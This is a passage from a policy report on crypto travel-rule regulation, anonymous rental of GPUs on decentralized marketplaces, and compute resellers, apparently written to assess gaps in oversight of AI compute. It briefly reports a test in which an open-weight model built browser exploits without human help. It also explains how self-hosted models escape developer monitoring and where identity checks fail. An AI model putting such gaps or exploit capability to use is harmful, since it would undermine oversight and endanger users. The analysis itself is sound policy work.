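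Under the FATF standard, the sending VASP sends the receiving VASP its customer's name, account number or wallet address, and one detail that distinguishes the customer from others with the same name, such as a home address, an identity number, or a date and place of birth. It also sends the recipient's name and account number or wallet address. This information must arrive before the transfer or with it. The sending VASP has verified its own customer but usually relies on that customer to identify the recipient. The receiving VASP can check the recipient's name against its own customer records. Both companies screen the names against sanctions lists and keep them for investigators.

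A bank's payment order includes the names along with the amount, but a blockchain transfer contains only addresses and an amount, and adding names to it would make them public. VASPs therefore send the names separately, over several competing private messaging systems. The computers that process the transfer don't check whether the names were sent, so coins can arrive without them. The sending VASP must also work out which company, if any, controls the destination address, because an exchange's address looks just like the address of a wallet on somebody's phone.

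### Thresholds and self-custodied wallets

The rules differ in how they treat small transfers and transfers to self-custodied wallets.

| | When the full information is required | Transfers to or from a self-custodied wallet |
|---|---|---|
| FATF standard | Countries may set a threshold of up to $1,000 or €1,000. Below it, names and wallet addresses are enough, and VASPs need not verify them unless they suspect a crime | The VASP collects both names from its own customer |
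| United States | From $3,000 | No special rule |
| European Union | Every transfer by a VASP | The VASP collects both names and, above €1,000, assesses whether its customer controls the wallet |

The US threshold is three times the maximum FATF allows for cryptocurrency. In 2020 American regulators proposed cutting it to $250 for cross-border transfers and explicitly naming cryptocurrency in the rule. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reports that FinCEN has withdrawn the proposal. FinCEN had already said in 2019 that the existing rule covers cryptocurrency.

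The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1113* (2023) has applied to cryptocurrency since the end of 2024. A self-custodied wallet has no company behind it to receive the names, so the exchange keeps them itself. If a customer deposits more than €1,000 from such a wallet, Article 16 requires the exchange to take "adequate measures" to assess whether the customer owns or controls it. According to a legal summary by CryptoSlate, a cryptocurrency news site, the same applies to withdrawals, and the regulation does not ban transfers to self-custodied wallets. If the wallet belongs to somebody else, the exchange has to consider the risk and may need to identify that person, but it can still make the transfer.

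An exchange can test ownership by asking the customer to sign a short message with the wallet's private key, or to send a small amount, chosen by the exchange, from the wallet. Either test is better evidence than a name typed into a form, but it shows only that the customer, or someone helping the customer, could use the key at that moment. Other people may have copies of the key. The customer can also send the coins to a stranger a minute later, so the exchange learns only who first held them outside its own accounts.

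Singapore is stricter about self-custodied wallets. FATF reports that VASPs there are expected to take extra precautions, such as allowing transfers only to the customer's own wallet and verifying that the customer owns it. An exchange that does this will not send funds directly to another person's wallet, but the customer can still withdraw them to their own wallet and send them on from there.

From July 10, 2027, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will ban anonymous cryptocurrency accounts at VASPs, as well as accounts that obscure transactions, including through coins designed to hide them. The ban applies to companies that keep accounts for others, not to self-custodied wallets or to wallet software companies that have no access to the coins.

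### Where the American proposals stand

FinCEN once planned to go further than the travel rule. In December 2020, its *Requirements for Certain Transactions Involving Convertible Virtual Currency or Digital Assets* proposed that banks and money services businesses, including exchanges, keep records and verify their own customers' identities when those customers made transactions above $3,000 with self-custodied wallets. The businesses would also have had to report such transactions above $10,000, as the law firm Reed Smith (2020) explained.

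The industry called the plan unworkable. According to FinCEN's summary, the duties would have fallen on banks and money services businesses. An exchange would have had to ask its customer for the other party's name and address, and it could rarely have checked the answer. The Digital Chamber, a trade association, overstated the proposal when it argued that wallet users themselves would have had to collect and report information about everyone they dealt with, which is usually impossible when the other party is known only by a wallet address.

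Sources give different dates for the end of this proposal. CryptoSlate reports that the Treasury's regulatory agenda listed it as withdrawn on April 12, 2024, while Ostroff, writing for a consumer finance law blog, dates the official withdrawal to August 19 of that year. Pape (2026), in *Fincen scraps crypto mixer rule built to fight ransomware*, reports that FinCEN, citing the Trump administration's deregulatory agenda, formally dropped it in the fall of 2026 together with a proposed rule on mixers. As of December 2026, American exchanges still have to identify their own customers and report suspicious transactions, but no federal rule requires them to find out who owns a self-custodied wallet.

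The rules for stablecoin issuers are not yet complete. The GENIUS Act, the 2025 US stablecoin law, takes effect on January 18, 2027. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) reports that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, finished its main rule in October 2026. That rule covers matters such as reserves and redemption, but leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rulemaking.

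Three Treasury proposals from 2026 deal with the rest:

- In April, FinCEN and OFAC (2026), the latter being the Treasury's sanctions office, proposed to treat licensed issuers as financial institutions with full anti-money-laundering duties. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that issuers would need the technical ability to block, freeze and reject forbidden transactions.
- In June, FinCEN and the banking regulators proposed identity checks for issuers' direct customers only. They preliminarily rejected a "global" duty to check customers as unfeasible, according to Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*. The comment period ran until August 21.
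- In August, the Treasury proposed to extend liability under the act to exchanges, as described by Sanneh (2026), in *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net*. The proposal raised new questions about coins issued abroad.

None of the three appears to have become final by early December 2026, six weeks before the act takes effect. If the June proposal is adopted unchanged, an American issuer will have to identify the exchange that buys its coins, but not the people who later hold them in their own wallets.

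### One payment, four links

The $16,000 payment for eight GPUs can show where names stop being passed along with the coins. Suppose a first holder withdraws stablecoins from a licensed exchange and sells them to a renter, who uses them to pay a server company. The last of these three transfers can go to either of two places.

| Transfer | Does the travel rule apply? | Who holds a name? |
|---|---|---|
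| Exchange to the first holder's wallet | Yes, to the exchange | The exchange has the first holder's verified name |
| First holder's wallet to the renter's wallet | No | No one has a duty to ask |
| Renter's wallet to the server company's own wallet | No | The server company, if it chose to ask |
| Renter's wallet to the server company's account at a VASP | Yes in the EU, to the VASP | The VASP has the server company's verified name, and the renter's name as someone stated it |

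In the EU, the exchange must also assess whether the first holder controls the receiving wallet, because $16,000 is above the €1,000 threshold. Whether names can be traced after that depends on how the first holder and the renter met. A peer-to-peer exchange may have a record of their trade, but if they met in a chat group, they may know each other only by nicknames.

The rule applies to the last transfer only if the server company receives its money through a VASP, such as an exchange. Even then, the VASP has verified only the identity of its customer, the server company. A European VASP must also obtain the renter's name, but the name comes from the server company or the renter, and the ownership test shows only that the wallet doesn't belong to the server company. The VASP may decide that the risk justifies verifying the renter's identity, but if it doesn't, the name in its file may be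 invented.

Daily billing can also keep payments to a server company below the thresholds of $3,000 in the United States and €1,000 in Europe, since eight GPUs rented for a month cost about $533 a day. European VASPs would still have to record the names, but they would not automatically have to assess who controls the wallet.

### How many countries apply the rule

By mid-2026, most countries that regulate VASPs had put the rule into law. In FATF's 2026 survey, 91 of 109 jurisdictions had passed legislation and another 11 were doing so. A year earlier, 85 of 117 had passed it. The share rose from 73% to 83%, partly because fewer jurisdictions answered; 91 of 117 would have been 78%. The figures are self-reported, and the 109 exclude countries that ban VASPs outright or have not decided how to treat them. FATF and its regional bodies have 205 members, so fewer than half are known to have the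 rule.

FATF tracks 69 jurisdictions that together make up about 97% of the virtual asset market. Schwartzman (2026), in *The Most Important Takeaways from the FATF's Seventh Targeted Update*, reports that 63 of them do not completely ban virtual asset service providers (VASPs). Of those 63, 55 have enacted the travel rule, four are working on it, and Argentina, Cambodia, Colombia and Vietnam have done neither.

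Only 36 of the 91 jurisdictions with travel rule legislation have issued a finding or directive or taken any other supervisory or enforcement action over the rule. The other 55 are 60% of the total, though FATF's summary describes them as "almost half". FATF points out that many of the laws are new, and that supervisors may be helping companies fix their shortcomings or may have cases that are still open.

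FATF's assessments are less favorable than the survey. Of the 149 jurisdictions it has assessed, 43 met or mostly met the requirement for preventive measures, which includes the travel rule. The requirement also covers ordinary customer checks and record keeping, so a country can fail it even if its travel rule is sound. Some of the assessments are several years old. Still, the gap between the survey's 91 jurisdictions and these 43 is a reason not to assume that a travel rule law works in practice.

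### When the other exchange has no rule

A transfer between two exchanges carries names only if both companies take part. The rule takes effect in different countries at different times, so one exchange may have to comply before the other does. Compliance officers call this the "sunrise issue".

Suppose a customer of a French exchange receives 16,000 USDT from an exchange in Argentina. The transfer comes without names because Argentine law doesn't require the sender's exchange to supply them. The blockchain has already recorded the transfer, so the French exchange cannot stop it and can only decide what to do with the coins now at its address. Article 17 of the European Union regulation requires it to have risk-based procedures for deciding whether to execute, reject, return or suspend such a transfer. In practice, it may hold the coins while it asks the Argentine exchange or its own customer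 for the missing details. If the Argentine exchange repeatedly fails to supply names, the French exchange may have to warn it and eventually stop dealing with it.

When a transfer goes the other way, the French exchange must send the names, but the Argentine exchange may not use a compatible messaging system or may not protect the data it receives. The French exchange then has to find another secure way to deliver the names or turn its customer away. Customers who find this tiresome can move to a less careful exchange, so companies that obey the rule can lose business.

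Schwartzman, who works for the travel rule software company Notabene, argues that the counterparties of compliant exchanges, which used to have no legal duty to answer, now have one that nobody enforces. The compliant exchanges, he says, still receive incomplete data and bear the cost. Notabene sells its software to companies that must comply, so it has an interest in stricter enforcement, but FATF's count of 55 supports the argument.

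The travel rule is harder to apply in countries that ban VASPs. In 2026, 33 of 144 jurisdictions (23%) prohibited them fully or in part, up from 11% in 2023. A complete ban leaves no licensed company to send or receive names. If people keep trading through unlicensed brokers, exchanges elsewhere receive their transfers but have no one to ask about the sender. Still, 16 of the 21 jurisdictions with a complete ban reported taking action against illegal operators.

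### Privacy, data security and people without papers

Critics of financial identification object that it exposes lawful customers in order to find a few criminals. The objection is stronger for cryptocurrency than for bank transfers. An exchange that runs an ownership test for a single transfer learns who owns the blockchain address and can read every payment that address has made or will make, whereas a bank can't use a stranger's account number to look up their other payments. The exchange may also record the name of a recipient who has never been its customer and never agreed to its terms.

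European law addresses the privacy concern mainly by restricting what companies may do with the data. VASPs may use it only to combat money laundering and terrorist financing, not for commercial purposes, and must normally delete it after five years. Regulators can also argue that customers have already shown their passports to an exchange, so the travel rule gives their names to only one more company. That argument is reasonable for transfers between two exchanges but weaker for self-custodied wallets, where the new information links a person to a public payment history.

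Restrictions on use don't help once somebody has stolen the data. In 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy the records of nearly 70,000 customers, including home addresses, images of identity documents and account balances. Swindlers can use a list of cryptocurrency holders and their home addresses, and so can robbers, who can force a victim to make a payment that no bank can reverse. FATF requires VASPs to transmit the data securely, but each transfer leaves a copy with two companies instead of one.

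Identity checks can also exclude people. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and FATF notes that people in countries with unstable currencies use stablecoins to store their savings. Someone in both situations may have no way to hold dollars except in a self-custodied wallet. FATF responds that its standards allow accounts with reduced checks if the amounts are limited. This seems a reasonable compromise for a family with $200 in savings, because a limit well above their savings would still stop a $16,000 payment. The compromise depends on companies offering such accounts, which earn them little.

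### Proposals to extend the rule

Regulators who want to identify people at more points in the chain have four main ideas. Each would apply at a different point, and none would require every private person to keep records.

A virtual asset service provider (VASP) can count how many transfers separate a wallet from the last one that belonged to an identified customer. FATF lists a self-custodied wallet as a warning sign if it is several transfers away from a wallet covered by the travel rule. A VASP could ask customers who use such wallets more questions or refuse their coins.

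A licensed payment company in Singapore reviewed risky transactions one transfer beyond its own customers. It found that two wallets it held for customers had received $5.9 million and $250,000 in USDT from the same outside wallet, which had earlier received $200,000 from a wallet connected with terrorist financing. A check of only the direct sender might have missed this link. But the $200,000 equals only about 3% of what the two wallets received from the outside wallet, and FATF doesn't say that the customers knew about it.

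The number of innocent people affected also grows quickly with distance. If each wallet pays ten others, up to 1,000 wallets are three transfers away from a given wallet, and up to 100,000 are five away. Anyone can add distance by moving coins between their own wallets. In the GPU example, looking back two transfers from the renter's wallet would lead to the first holder's name, not the renter's.

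An allow-list of verified wallets, like the one planned for the Swiss franc stablecoin, would block the payment from the first holder unless the renter had passed a check. Of the four ideas, only this one would ensure that every wallet in the chain has a verified owner. The company that did the check can keep the renter's name from the server company and the public.

An allow-list applies to only one coin, so it changes little if the server company also accepts a coin without one and the renter can use that instead. A government could require allow-lists for every coin issued on its territory, but people could still use foreign coins or ether. Hong Kong's regulator lets new issuers start with an allow-list but expects them to plan other safeguards in case they later open the coin to more users. It has also looked at digital identity systems that might reduce anonymity when people trade the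 coins among themselves.

FATF suggests that countries consider requiring issuers to monitor how their coins circulate and perhaps report on it regularly. More monitoring would help issuers decide which wallets to freeze, but they still wouldn't know who is renting the computing power. To learn that, they would need something like the "global" customer check that American regulators preliminarily rejected.

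Some VASPs cap how much a customer can send to a self-custodied wallet, and some countries refuse to license platforms that allow such transfers. A cap of $1,000 a day would stretch the first transfer in the example over 16 days. A complete ban would keep coins bought at licensed exchanges inside the regulated system, but people could still send each other the roughly $192 billion of USDT and USDC already in self-custody. It would also prevent every lawful customer from moving coins into their own custody, including those who fear that their exchange will fail.

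Issuers could combine a limit with an allow-list, so that unverified wallets can make only small payments. FATF mentions this combination as a way to include people who cannot pass a full check. But a person can create any number of wallets for free, so a limit on each one would restrain a determined buyer only if the issuer could tell which wallets belong to the same person.

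## GPU marketplaces that take cryptocurrency

In the example so far, the $16,000 went to a server company, which could ask for the renter's name even if no law on payments requires it. A decentralized GPU marketplace replaces that company with a program on a blockchain, which matches renters with machine owners and holds the money during the rental. The owners could still ask for renters' names, but the program completes the sale whether or not they do.

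### One rental, step by step

Akash Network is one of the longest-running and best documented of these marketplaces. Most of its providers, the owners of the machines, have been data center operators.

Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes the rental process. The renter writes a file that lists the software to run, the hardware it needs and the highest acceptable price. The software comes in containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run on someone else's machine. The renter then signs a blockchain transaction that publishes the request and puts a deposit of at least about $5 into escrow.

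Providers' software automatically bids on new requests, usually within two minutes. The renter accepts one bid, not necessarily the lowest, and a second transaction creates a lease that fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The renter's computer then sends detailed instructions directly to the provider, which downloads the containers and starts them, typically within a minute.

During the lease, the escrow pays the provider each time the network adds a block, about every six seconds. Eight H100s at $2.74 each would cost $21.92 an hour, or about 3.7 cents per block. When the renter closes the lease, the rest of the deposit goes back to the renter's wallet. If the deposit runs out first, the containers stop immediately.

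Paying in such small steps removes a commercial reason for asking who the customer is. A cloud company that bills at the end of the month can lose up to a month's rent if a customer doesn't pay, so it wants a card or a name, whereas an Akash provider risks only a few seconds' rent.

The escrow holds ACT, a credit worth about one dollar that its holder cannot transfer. A renter gets ACT by destroying an equal value of AKT, Akash's cryptocurrency, or by paying with a credit card on Akash's website. The provider converts the ACT it earns back into AKT. Until March 2026, renters paid in a copy of the stablecoin USDC, according to TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*, which summarizes research by the analytics firm Messari. Akash changed the system because those payments created little demand for AKT. A provider pays for electricity in ordinary money,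 so it will usually sell some of its AKT at an exchange. The exchange may identify the provider, but it receives no information about the renter.

Some of this may change because AKT holders voted in November 2026 to move the coin to another blockchain, Solana (Daodu, 2026, *Akash Network Is Moving Its AI Cloud From Its Own Blockchain*). Moving the marketplace itself requires a separate vote, which has no date yet.

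### What each party learns about the renter

Anyone can look up a lease on the blockchain and see the renter's wallet address, the hardware requested, the price, the provider and the length of the lease. The public can learn much less about a customer of an ordinary cloud company. But the blockchain doesn't record the renter's name, as is true of any payment on a public blockchain.

According to Akash Network's *Providers & Leases*, the instructions a provider receives include the program's settings and, for private software, the credentials for downloading it. The renter sends these instructions over the internet with a certificate or similar proof that they control the account behind the lease, but this proof doesn't identify them. The provider can also log the renter's network address. Because the provider owns the machine, it may be able to read the program's memory and see, for example,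 which AI model is running.

Confidential computing is meant to keep a machine's owner from reading its memory by having the chip encrypt it. Akash's developers listed the feature among the work they wanted the community to fund for the second quarter of 2026, according to Polkachu's *Core Engineering* (2026). Simplify's *Akash Network*, a company profile, reports that the feature arrived in July but lacked tools for attestation, which proves to a renter that the encryption is on. A hospital that processes patient records has good reason to want this protection, but the encryption also leaves a provider who is willing to help an investigator with less evidence to hand over.

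When a renter pays by card, the card's issuer usually knows who they are, but paying in AKT involves no payment processor.

Akash has a system of checks for providers. Some have passed security audits, and renters can choose to accept bids only from those. None of the steps in Akash's documentation requires renters to prove who they are.

Unlike a marketplace, an ordinary GPU cloud that accepts cryptocurrency signs up its own customers and rents them machines it owns or leases. It may use a payment company to turn the coins into dollars.

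| | Decentralized marketplace | GPU cloud that accepts cryptocurrency |
|---|---|---|
| To sign up, the renter needs | A wallet | An account, usually with an email address |
| The public can see | The hardware, price, provider and length of the lease | At most a payment between two addresses |
| The payment processor knows | Nothing, because a cryptocurrency payment has no processor | The cloud company's identity and the renter's wallet address |
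| The machine's owner knows | The renter's wallet address, network address and program settings | The account details, network address and usage, if the cloud company owns the machine |

A cloud company can add identity checks to its sign-up page, but a marketplace may not have a single one, so each provider, or whoever maintains the program or runs the website, would have to add the checks.

*Decentralized Compute & DePIN Networks*, published by D-Central, which repairs bitcoin-mining equipment, compares 12 decentralized computing networks. D-Central reports that one of them, io.net, also accepts ordinary money, which it converts into its own coin. Another, Aethir, signs contracts with business customers for sustained work. Those businesses have presumably given their names, so some of these networks' revenue comes from identifiable customers.

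### Advertised and usable hardware

Networks advertise far more hardware than their customers use. In *Where AI meets blockchain*, Wu (2026) reports for the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance that io.net lists 327,000 registered devices, but only about 2,000 to 7,000 (0.6% to 2.1%) are active on a typical day, depending on the measure. The registered total includes old registrations and fake devices that flooded the network in 2024. Wu notes that any marketplace has more supply than demand at a given moment, but that no independent body monitors the gap between claimed and actual capacity.

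Akash's counts are much smaller. TokenPost reports that an average of 334 GPUs were available in the first quarter of 2026 and that renters used 84 of them. This is 25%, but TokenPost gives the utilization as 33.7%, perhaps because Messari averaged it differently. Indiebuidl's *Akash Network AKT* (2026) counted 249 GPUs in a June snapshot, 119 of them active.

Akash Network claimed more than 1,000 GPUs and an average utilization of 60% for 2025. But the percentage changes in Messari's data imply that only about 790 GPUs were available in the last quarter of that year and about 200 were in use, again a utilization of 25%.

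The research firm SemiAnalysis tested a marketplace called GPU.net for ClusterMAX, its rating of GPU clouds. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *GPU.net* that the marketplace advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers, with H100s at $2.15 an hour. But every SXM H100 and H200 appeared to be unavailable, and attempts to rent them produced a booking error. The H200 is an H100 with more memory. SXM chips sit together on one board with fast links between them, as in the eight-GPU server this report uses as a comparison.

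The testers managed to rent three other GPUs. One was a PCIe H100, which plugs into an ordinary server, and the other two were L40S chips, a less powerful model, in a single machine. Both machines started in about two minutes, but one lacked the drivers its GPU needed and the other lacked Docker, the usual software for running containers. The testers traced the H100 to a NexGen Cloud data center in Montreal and the other machine to a Sharon AI data center in Melbourne.

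GPUs that testers can't rent may be real but already rented to other customers. But a marketplace that lists the stock of 42 companies can easily overstate what is available. Those companies may also sell the same machines directly or through other marketplaces, so adding up the advertised totals could count some GPUs several times.

The test also showed that a renter on a cryptocurrency marketplace may be using an ordinary company's machine. NexGen Cloud and Sharon AI have offices, staff and electricity bills, and a government could require such companies to find out who uses their hardware. They would probably need the marketplace's help, because renters deal with the marketplace, as they would with any reseller.

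Akash had only about 60 active providers in the first half of 2026, so a regulator could write to each of them. The United States could probably regulate much of the marketplaces' supply on its own. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, and about 10% to China. The marketplaces' supply may be distributed differently, but those that draw on commercial data centers are limited to places that have the chips.

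Home computers would be harder to regulate. In early 2026, Akash opened sign-ups for Homenode, a program for people who want to rent out gaming GPUs such as the RTX 4090 (Javed, 2026, *Q1 2026 Report*). D-Central lists more than 25,000 personal machines on Spheron, a figure it marks as unverified, and more than 30,000 community machines on Theta. On these figures, a rule requiring every owner to identify renters would apply to tens of thousands of households, many of which could not carry out a proper check.

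### From revenue to GPUs

Customers' payments are a better measure of use than lists of hardware, because a network can't raise them just by registering more devices. To convert revenue into GPUs, divide it by the hourly price and by the 8,760 hours in a year:

GPUs running all year = annual revenue / (price per GPU-hour × 8,760).

At $2 per GPU-hour, $10 million a year buys 5 million GPU-hours. That is about 570 GPUs running all year, or 71 servers with eight GPUs each.

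At the yardstick price of $2.74 an hour, the same $10 million rents about 420 GPUs. That number depends on rental prices, which can change quickly. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported a 40% rise in H100 rents. But many GPUs on these networks are cheaper than an H100. Akash's 84 GPUs in use ran for a total of about 181,000 hours in the first quarter of 2026, and its lease revenue was $253,250. Even if all of that revenue had come from GPUs, the average price would have been $1.40 an hour.

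Akash's later figures fit the $2 assumption better. Indiebuidl quotes a proposal to AKT holders that put revenue at about $4,950 a day in May, up from $2,297 in February. At $2 an hour, $4,950 a day pays for 103 GPUs around the clock, close to the 119 that were active in June.

The table uses the same conversion for four networks. Livepeer, which mainly processes AI video, published its fees in *Real-time AI Video Drives Q1 ATHs* (2026). Bittensor's members sell the output of AI models and other services.

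| Network and period | Revenue | GPUs it would rent at $2 an hour | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, first quarter of 2026 | $253,250 | 59 | TokenPost |
| Livepeer, first quarter of 2026 | $257,300 | 60 | Livepeer |
| Bittensor, first quarter of 2026 | $43 million | 10,000 | Wu |
| Aethir, annual rate in the third quarter of 2025 | $166 million | 9,500 | D-Central, from Aethir's own claims |

The two large figures, Bittensor's and Aethir's, are the least reliable. Much of Bittensor's revenue may come from things other than GPU time. Aethir also claims more than 440,000 GPU containers, so its $166 million a year works out to about $377 per container, or four cents an hour. Either most of the containers stood idle or they were far less powerful than an H100.

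Revenue can understate how much hardware a network uses, because many networks reward machine owners with newly created coins on top of what customers pay. Wu reports that Chutes, Bittensor's leading sub-network, pays out 20 to 40 times as much in rewards as it earns from customers. If the owners spent all of these rewards on GPUs at market prices, $10 million in customer revenue would correspond to at least 11,000 GPUs rather than 570. Wu compares this to the early years of Amazon's and Google's clouds, which were also subsidized to grow. Anonymous renters benefit from the rewards as much as other customers do, for as long as the rewards last.

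Some published totals are wrong. Javed reports that customers had spent $5 million on Akash since it began. Simplify reports that they spent $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 alone, 20 times the lease revenue that Messari found.

These figures exclude ordinary GPU clouds that accept cryptocurrency. One such company taking in $1 million a year in cryptocurrency would match Akash's annualized first-quarter revenue.

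### The share of the world's computing power

According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by the research institute Epoch AI, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and about 16 million of these were in operation. Epoch AI converts sales of other chips into H100 equivalents by comparing the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Most of its sales estimates have an uncertainty range of about a factor of two, according to its *AI Chip Sales*.

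For $10 million, a buyer can rent about 570 GPUs for a year, or one in 28,000 of the world's total. Adding the four networks in the table to io.net's highest daily count gives nearly 27,000 GPUs, or about one in 600. This sum could be too low because it may miss subsidized machines, but it could also be too high because it counts every io.net device as an H100 and relies on Aethir's revenue claim. Even if the true number were five times as high, it would be less than 1% of the world's total.

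Total global AI computing capacity is also growing quickly, by about 3.3 times a year since 2022, according to *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson). *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the amount sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at about 2.5 times a year. Akash's lease revenue meanwhile fell from about $1 million in the first quarter of 2025 to about $250,000 a year later. Wu attributes part of the fall to the price of AKT, and revenue recovered somewhat in the spring.

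A renter who needs eight GPUs needs only a small share of the world's supply. If all 27,000 GPUs were H100s, they would fill more than 3,300 eight-GPU servers. But a large rental stands out on a small network. Akash took in about $6 for each new lease in early 2026, so a $16,000 rental would have been 2,700 times the average and about 6% of a quarter's revenue. Anyone watching the public ledger could have noticed the rental, but not who made it.

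Cryptocurrency businesses have a larger share of the market for model output, in which customers send requests to a model without renting the hardware it runs on. Seven of these businesses processed 226 billion tokens (short pieces of text, not coins) a day in October 2026, 7.5 times as much as in January, according to EconoTimes' *Seven Crypto-Native AI Providers Processed 226 Billion Tokens a Day in October* (2026). OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many model providers, handled 137 trillion tokens in one week in early September, or nearly 20 trillion a day. The seven businesses' volume was about 1.2% of that, although the two figures cover different months and overlap only in part. Customers of these businesses can use only the models on offer, and the provider can refuse a request, whereas someone who rents GPUs decides what runs on them.

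### What the hardware can run

Rented GPUs are well suited to running open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Each server can answer requests by itself, so the distance between servers matters little. If a provider disappears, a renter who has saved the data can start another copy of the model elsewhere.

Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which one of these models, the open-weight GLM 5.3, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser without human help. It worked out the weaknesses from patches that had not yet reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 per version. When people run such a model on hardware they rent themselves, its developer can't see their requests or cut them off.

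A renter with a fixed budget can run a few copies of a strong AI model or many copies of a weaker one. On a larger scale, Li and Bye (2026) estimate in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* that the chips produced over the next two years could support tens to hundreds of millions of agents that use today's most capable models, or billions that use cheaper ones.

Home GPUs are more limited because they have less memory. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes, so a 400-gigabyte model would need at least 17 cards. The cards would also have to exchange data for every word the model produces, which is slow over home internet connections. A single card is enough for a small model.

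The yardstick server can also fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The standard method needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because it stores the corrections and their running averages along with the parameters. The server's 640 gigabytes are enough for a model with up to about 40 billion parameters, or fewer once the training examples take up some of that memory. Other methods leave the original parameters unchanged and train a small addition to them, so the same server can adapt a considerably larger model.

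### Why large training runs are harder

Training a large model from scratch usually requires many GPUs to work in sync. Each one processes a different part of the data and calculates how the parameters should change. The GPUs then combine their results before starting the next step, so they all wait for the slowest.

Training runs usually use identical GPUs connected by a very fast network. The biotechnology company Iambic, a customer of the cloud company Lambda, reserves identical GPUs connected by InfiniBand, one such network, at a typical cost of $500,000 to $1 million a month, according to Sacra's *Lambda customer at Iambic Therapeutics on GPU infrastructure choices*. A marketplace that combines different GPUs from different owners offers neither identical chips nor fast links between them.

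Training a model with 72 billion parameters produces 72 billion corrections at each step. At two bytes each, they come to 144 gigabytes, or 1,152 gigabits. By a rough calculation, an InfiniBand link that carries 400 gigabits per second can send them in about three seconds, but an internet connection of one gigabit per second takes 19 minutes. At the slower speed, a run of 100,000 steps would spend more than three and a half years sending data.

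Researchers have reduced this problem by having the sites exchange data less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and the sites then combine what their copies have learned. Doing this once every 500 steps cuts the three and a half years to less than three days. The sites can also compress the data. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from each step. At least in the simplest version of the method, each site also has to hold a full copy of the model, which rules out most home computers.

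Distributed training now works for fairly large models. D-Central describes INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, as the first large language model that a decentralized group trained at scale. INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion parameters, received further training through reinforcement learning on machines around the world. In early 2026, more than 70 independent operators on Bittensor trained Covenant-72B, the largest decentralized training effort at the time. Wu reports that it matched commercially deployed open-weight models on standard benchmarks, but open-weight models vary so much in ability that this result doesn't show that Covenant-72B is near the frontier.

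The leading developers also have far more hardware. OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also estimates that a developer with one million H100s could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs on the scale of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Each run would therefore need tens of thousands of H100s, about as many as all the networks above combined may have had in use. Better distributed training methods would help with slow links, but not with the shortage of chips.

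Akash's developers included InfiniBand support in their work for the second quarter of 2026. It would let a renter connect several servers, but only within the same data center. A provider with hundreds of H100s connected this way needs a large building and a lot of electricity, so regulators would find it much more easily than someone with a gaming card at home.

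## Compute resellers and shared accounts

Regulators can easily find a large data center, but its owner may not know who is using the chips, because a customer who rents them can rent them out again. A chain of such sales can run from the data center's owner to a cloud company, a reseller, a sub-reseller and then the end user. Each seller has a contract with its direct customer and often knows nothing about anyone further down the chain.

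Most of these chains are ordinary business. Core Scientific leases data-center space to the GPU cloud CoreWeave. CoreWeave has rented GPUs to Microsoft, Microsoft has supplied computing power to OpenAI, and OpenAI sells access to its models to software companies with customers of their own. A small reseller may offer support in the local language, accept the local currency, or split a large contract into pieces that a small business can afford.

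### A chain of three contracts

Suppose a company in Texas owns 64 H100s and rents them all to a hosting company in Germany for a year. The German company rents one eight-GPU server to a reseller in Singapore, which rents it to someone for a month. Every seller carries out a full identity check.

| Contract | What the seller checks | Whose name the seller has |
|---|---|---|
| Texas owner to German host | Company register, beneficial owners | The German host |
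| German host to Singapore reseller | Company register, beneficial owners | The Singapore reseller |
| Singapore reseller to the renter | Passport | The renter |

Suppose a Texas company rents its chips to a German company, which rents them to a Singapore company, which rents them to the final renter. Even if each company identifies its own customer, the Texas company has no record of the final renter. An investigator who starts in Texas needs the German company's files to find the Singapore company, and the Singapore company's files to find the renter, which may take legal requests in three countries. If each company has a usable record 90% of the time, the investigator finds the renter 73% of the time (0.9³). If each has one 70% of the time, the figure falls to 34%.

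If the Singapore reseller had asked only for an email address, the other two companies' files would look the same. The Texas owner could require the German company to check its customers, as the proposed US rule for cloud companies would require for foreign resellers, but it would be relying on checks by companies it has never dealt with. An owner with 50 resellers, each with 50 sub-resellers that have 200 customers each, makes 50 checks and serves 500,000 customers.

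Each reseller normally adds to the price. If both resellers add 10%, a month's rental that costs $16,000 in Texas costs the renter $19,360. A reseller that undercuts the original provider must therefore be getting its supply unusually cheap, perhaps through a bulk discount, free trial credit or theft.

### Resold servers and GPUs

A hosting company can resell a whole server or divide it into virtual machines, which behave like separate computers. Nvidia lets customers split an H100 into as many as seven parts, so one eight-GPU server could have 56 users at once. The reseller runs the software that keeps these users apart and can see who is using which part, while the hardware's owner sees one customer, one electricity bill and the combined network traffic.

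Resellers often lease network addresses as well. Someone who complains about an attack from one of these addresses may reach a company that can only forward the complaint to its customer, who may forward it again.

The owner can always switch the machine off, but if it has 56 users, that could cut off 55 who have done nothing wrong. The owner will therefore usually ask the reseller to deal with the problem. This works well when the reseller wants to keep its contract, but badly when it is protecting its customer.

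### Resold access to AI models

Access to a model is easier to resell than a server, because the reseller only has to forward text. The customer's software sends a request to the reseller, which passes it to the model's developer through its own account and returns the answer. Services such as OpenRouter do this under agreements with the developers, but a large gray market does it without permission. Most of its customers are in China, where Anthropic, the developer of Claude, does not sell access.

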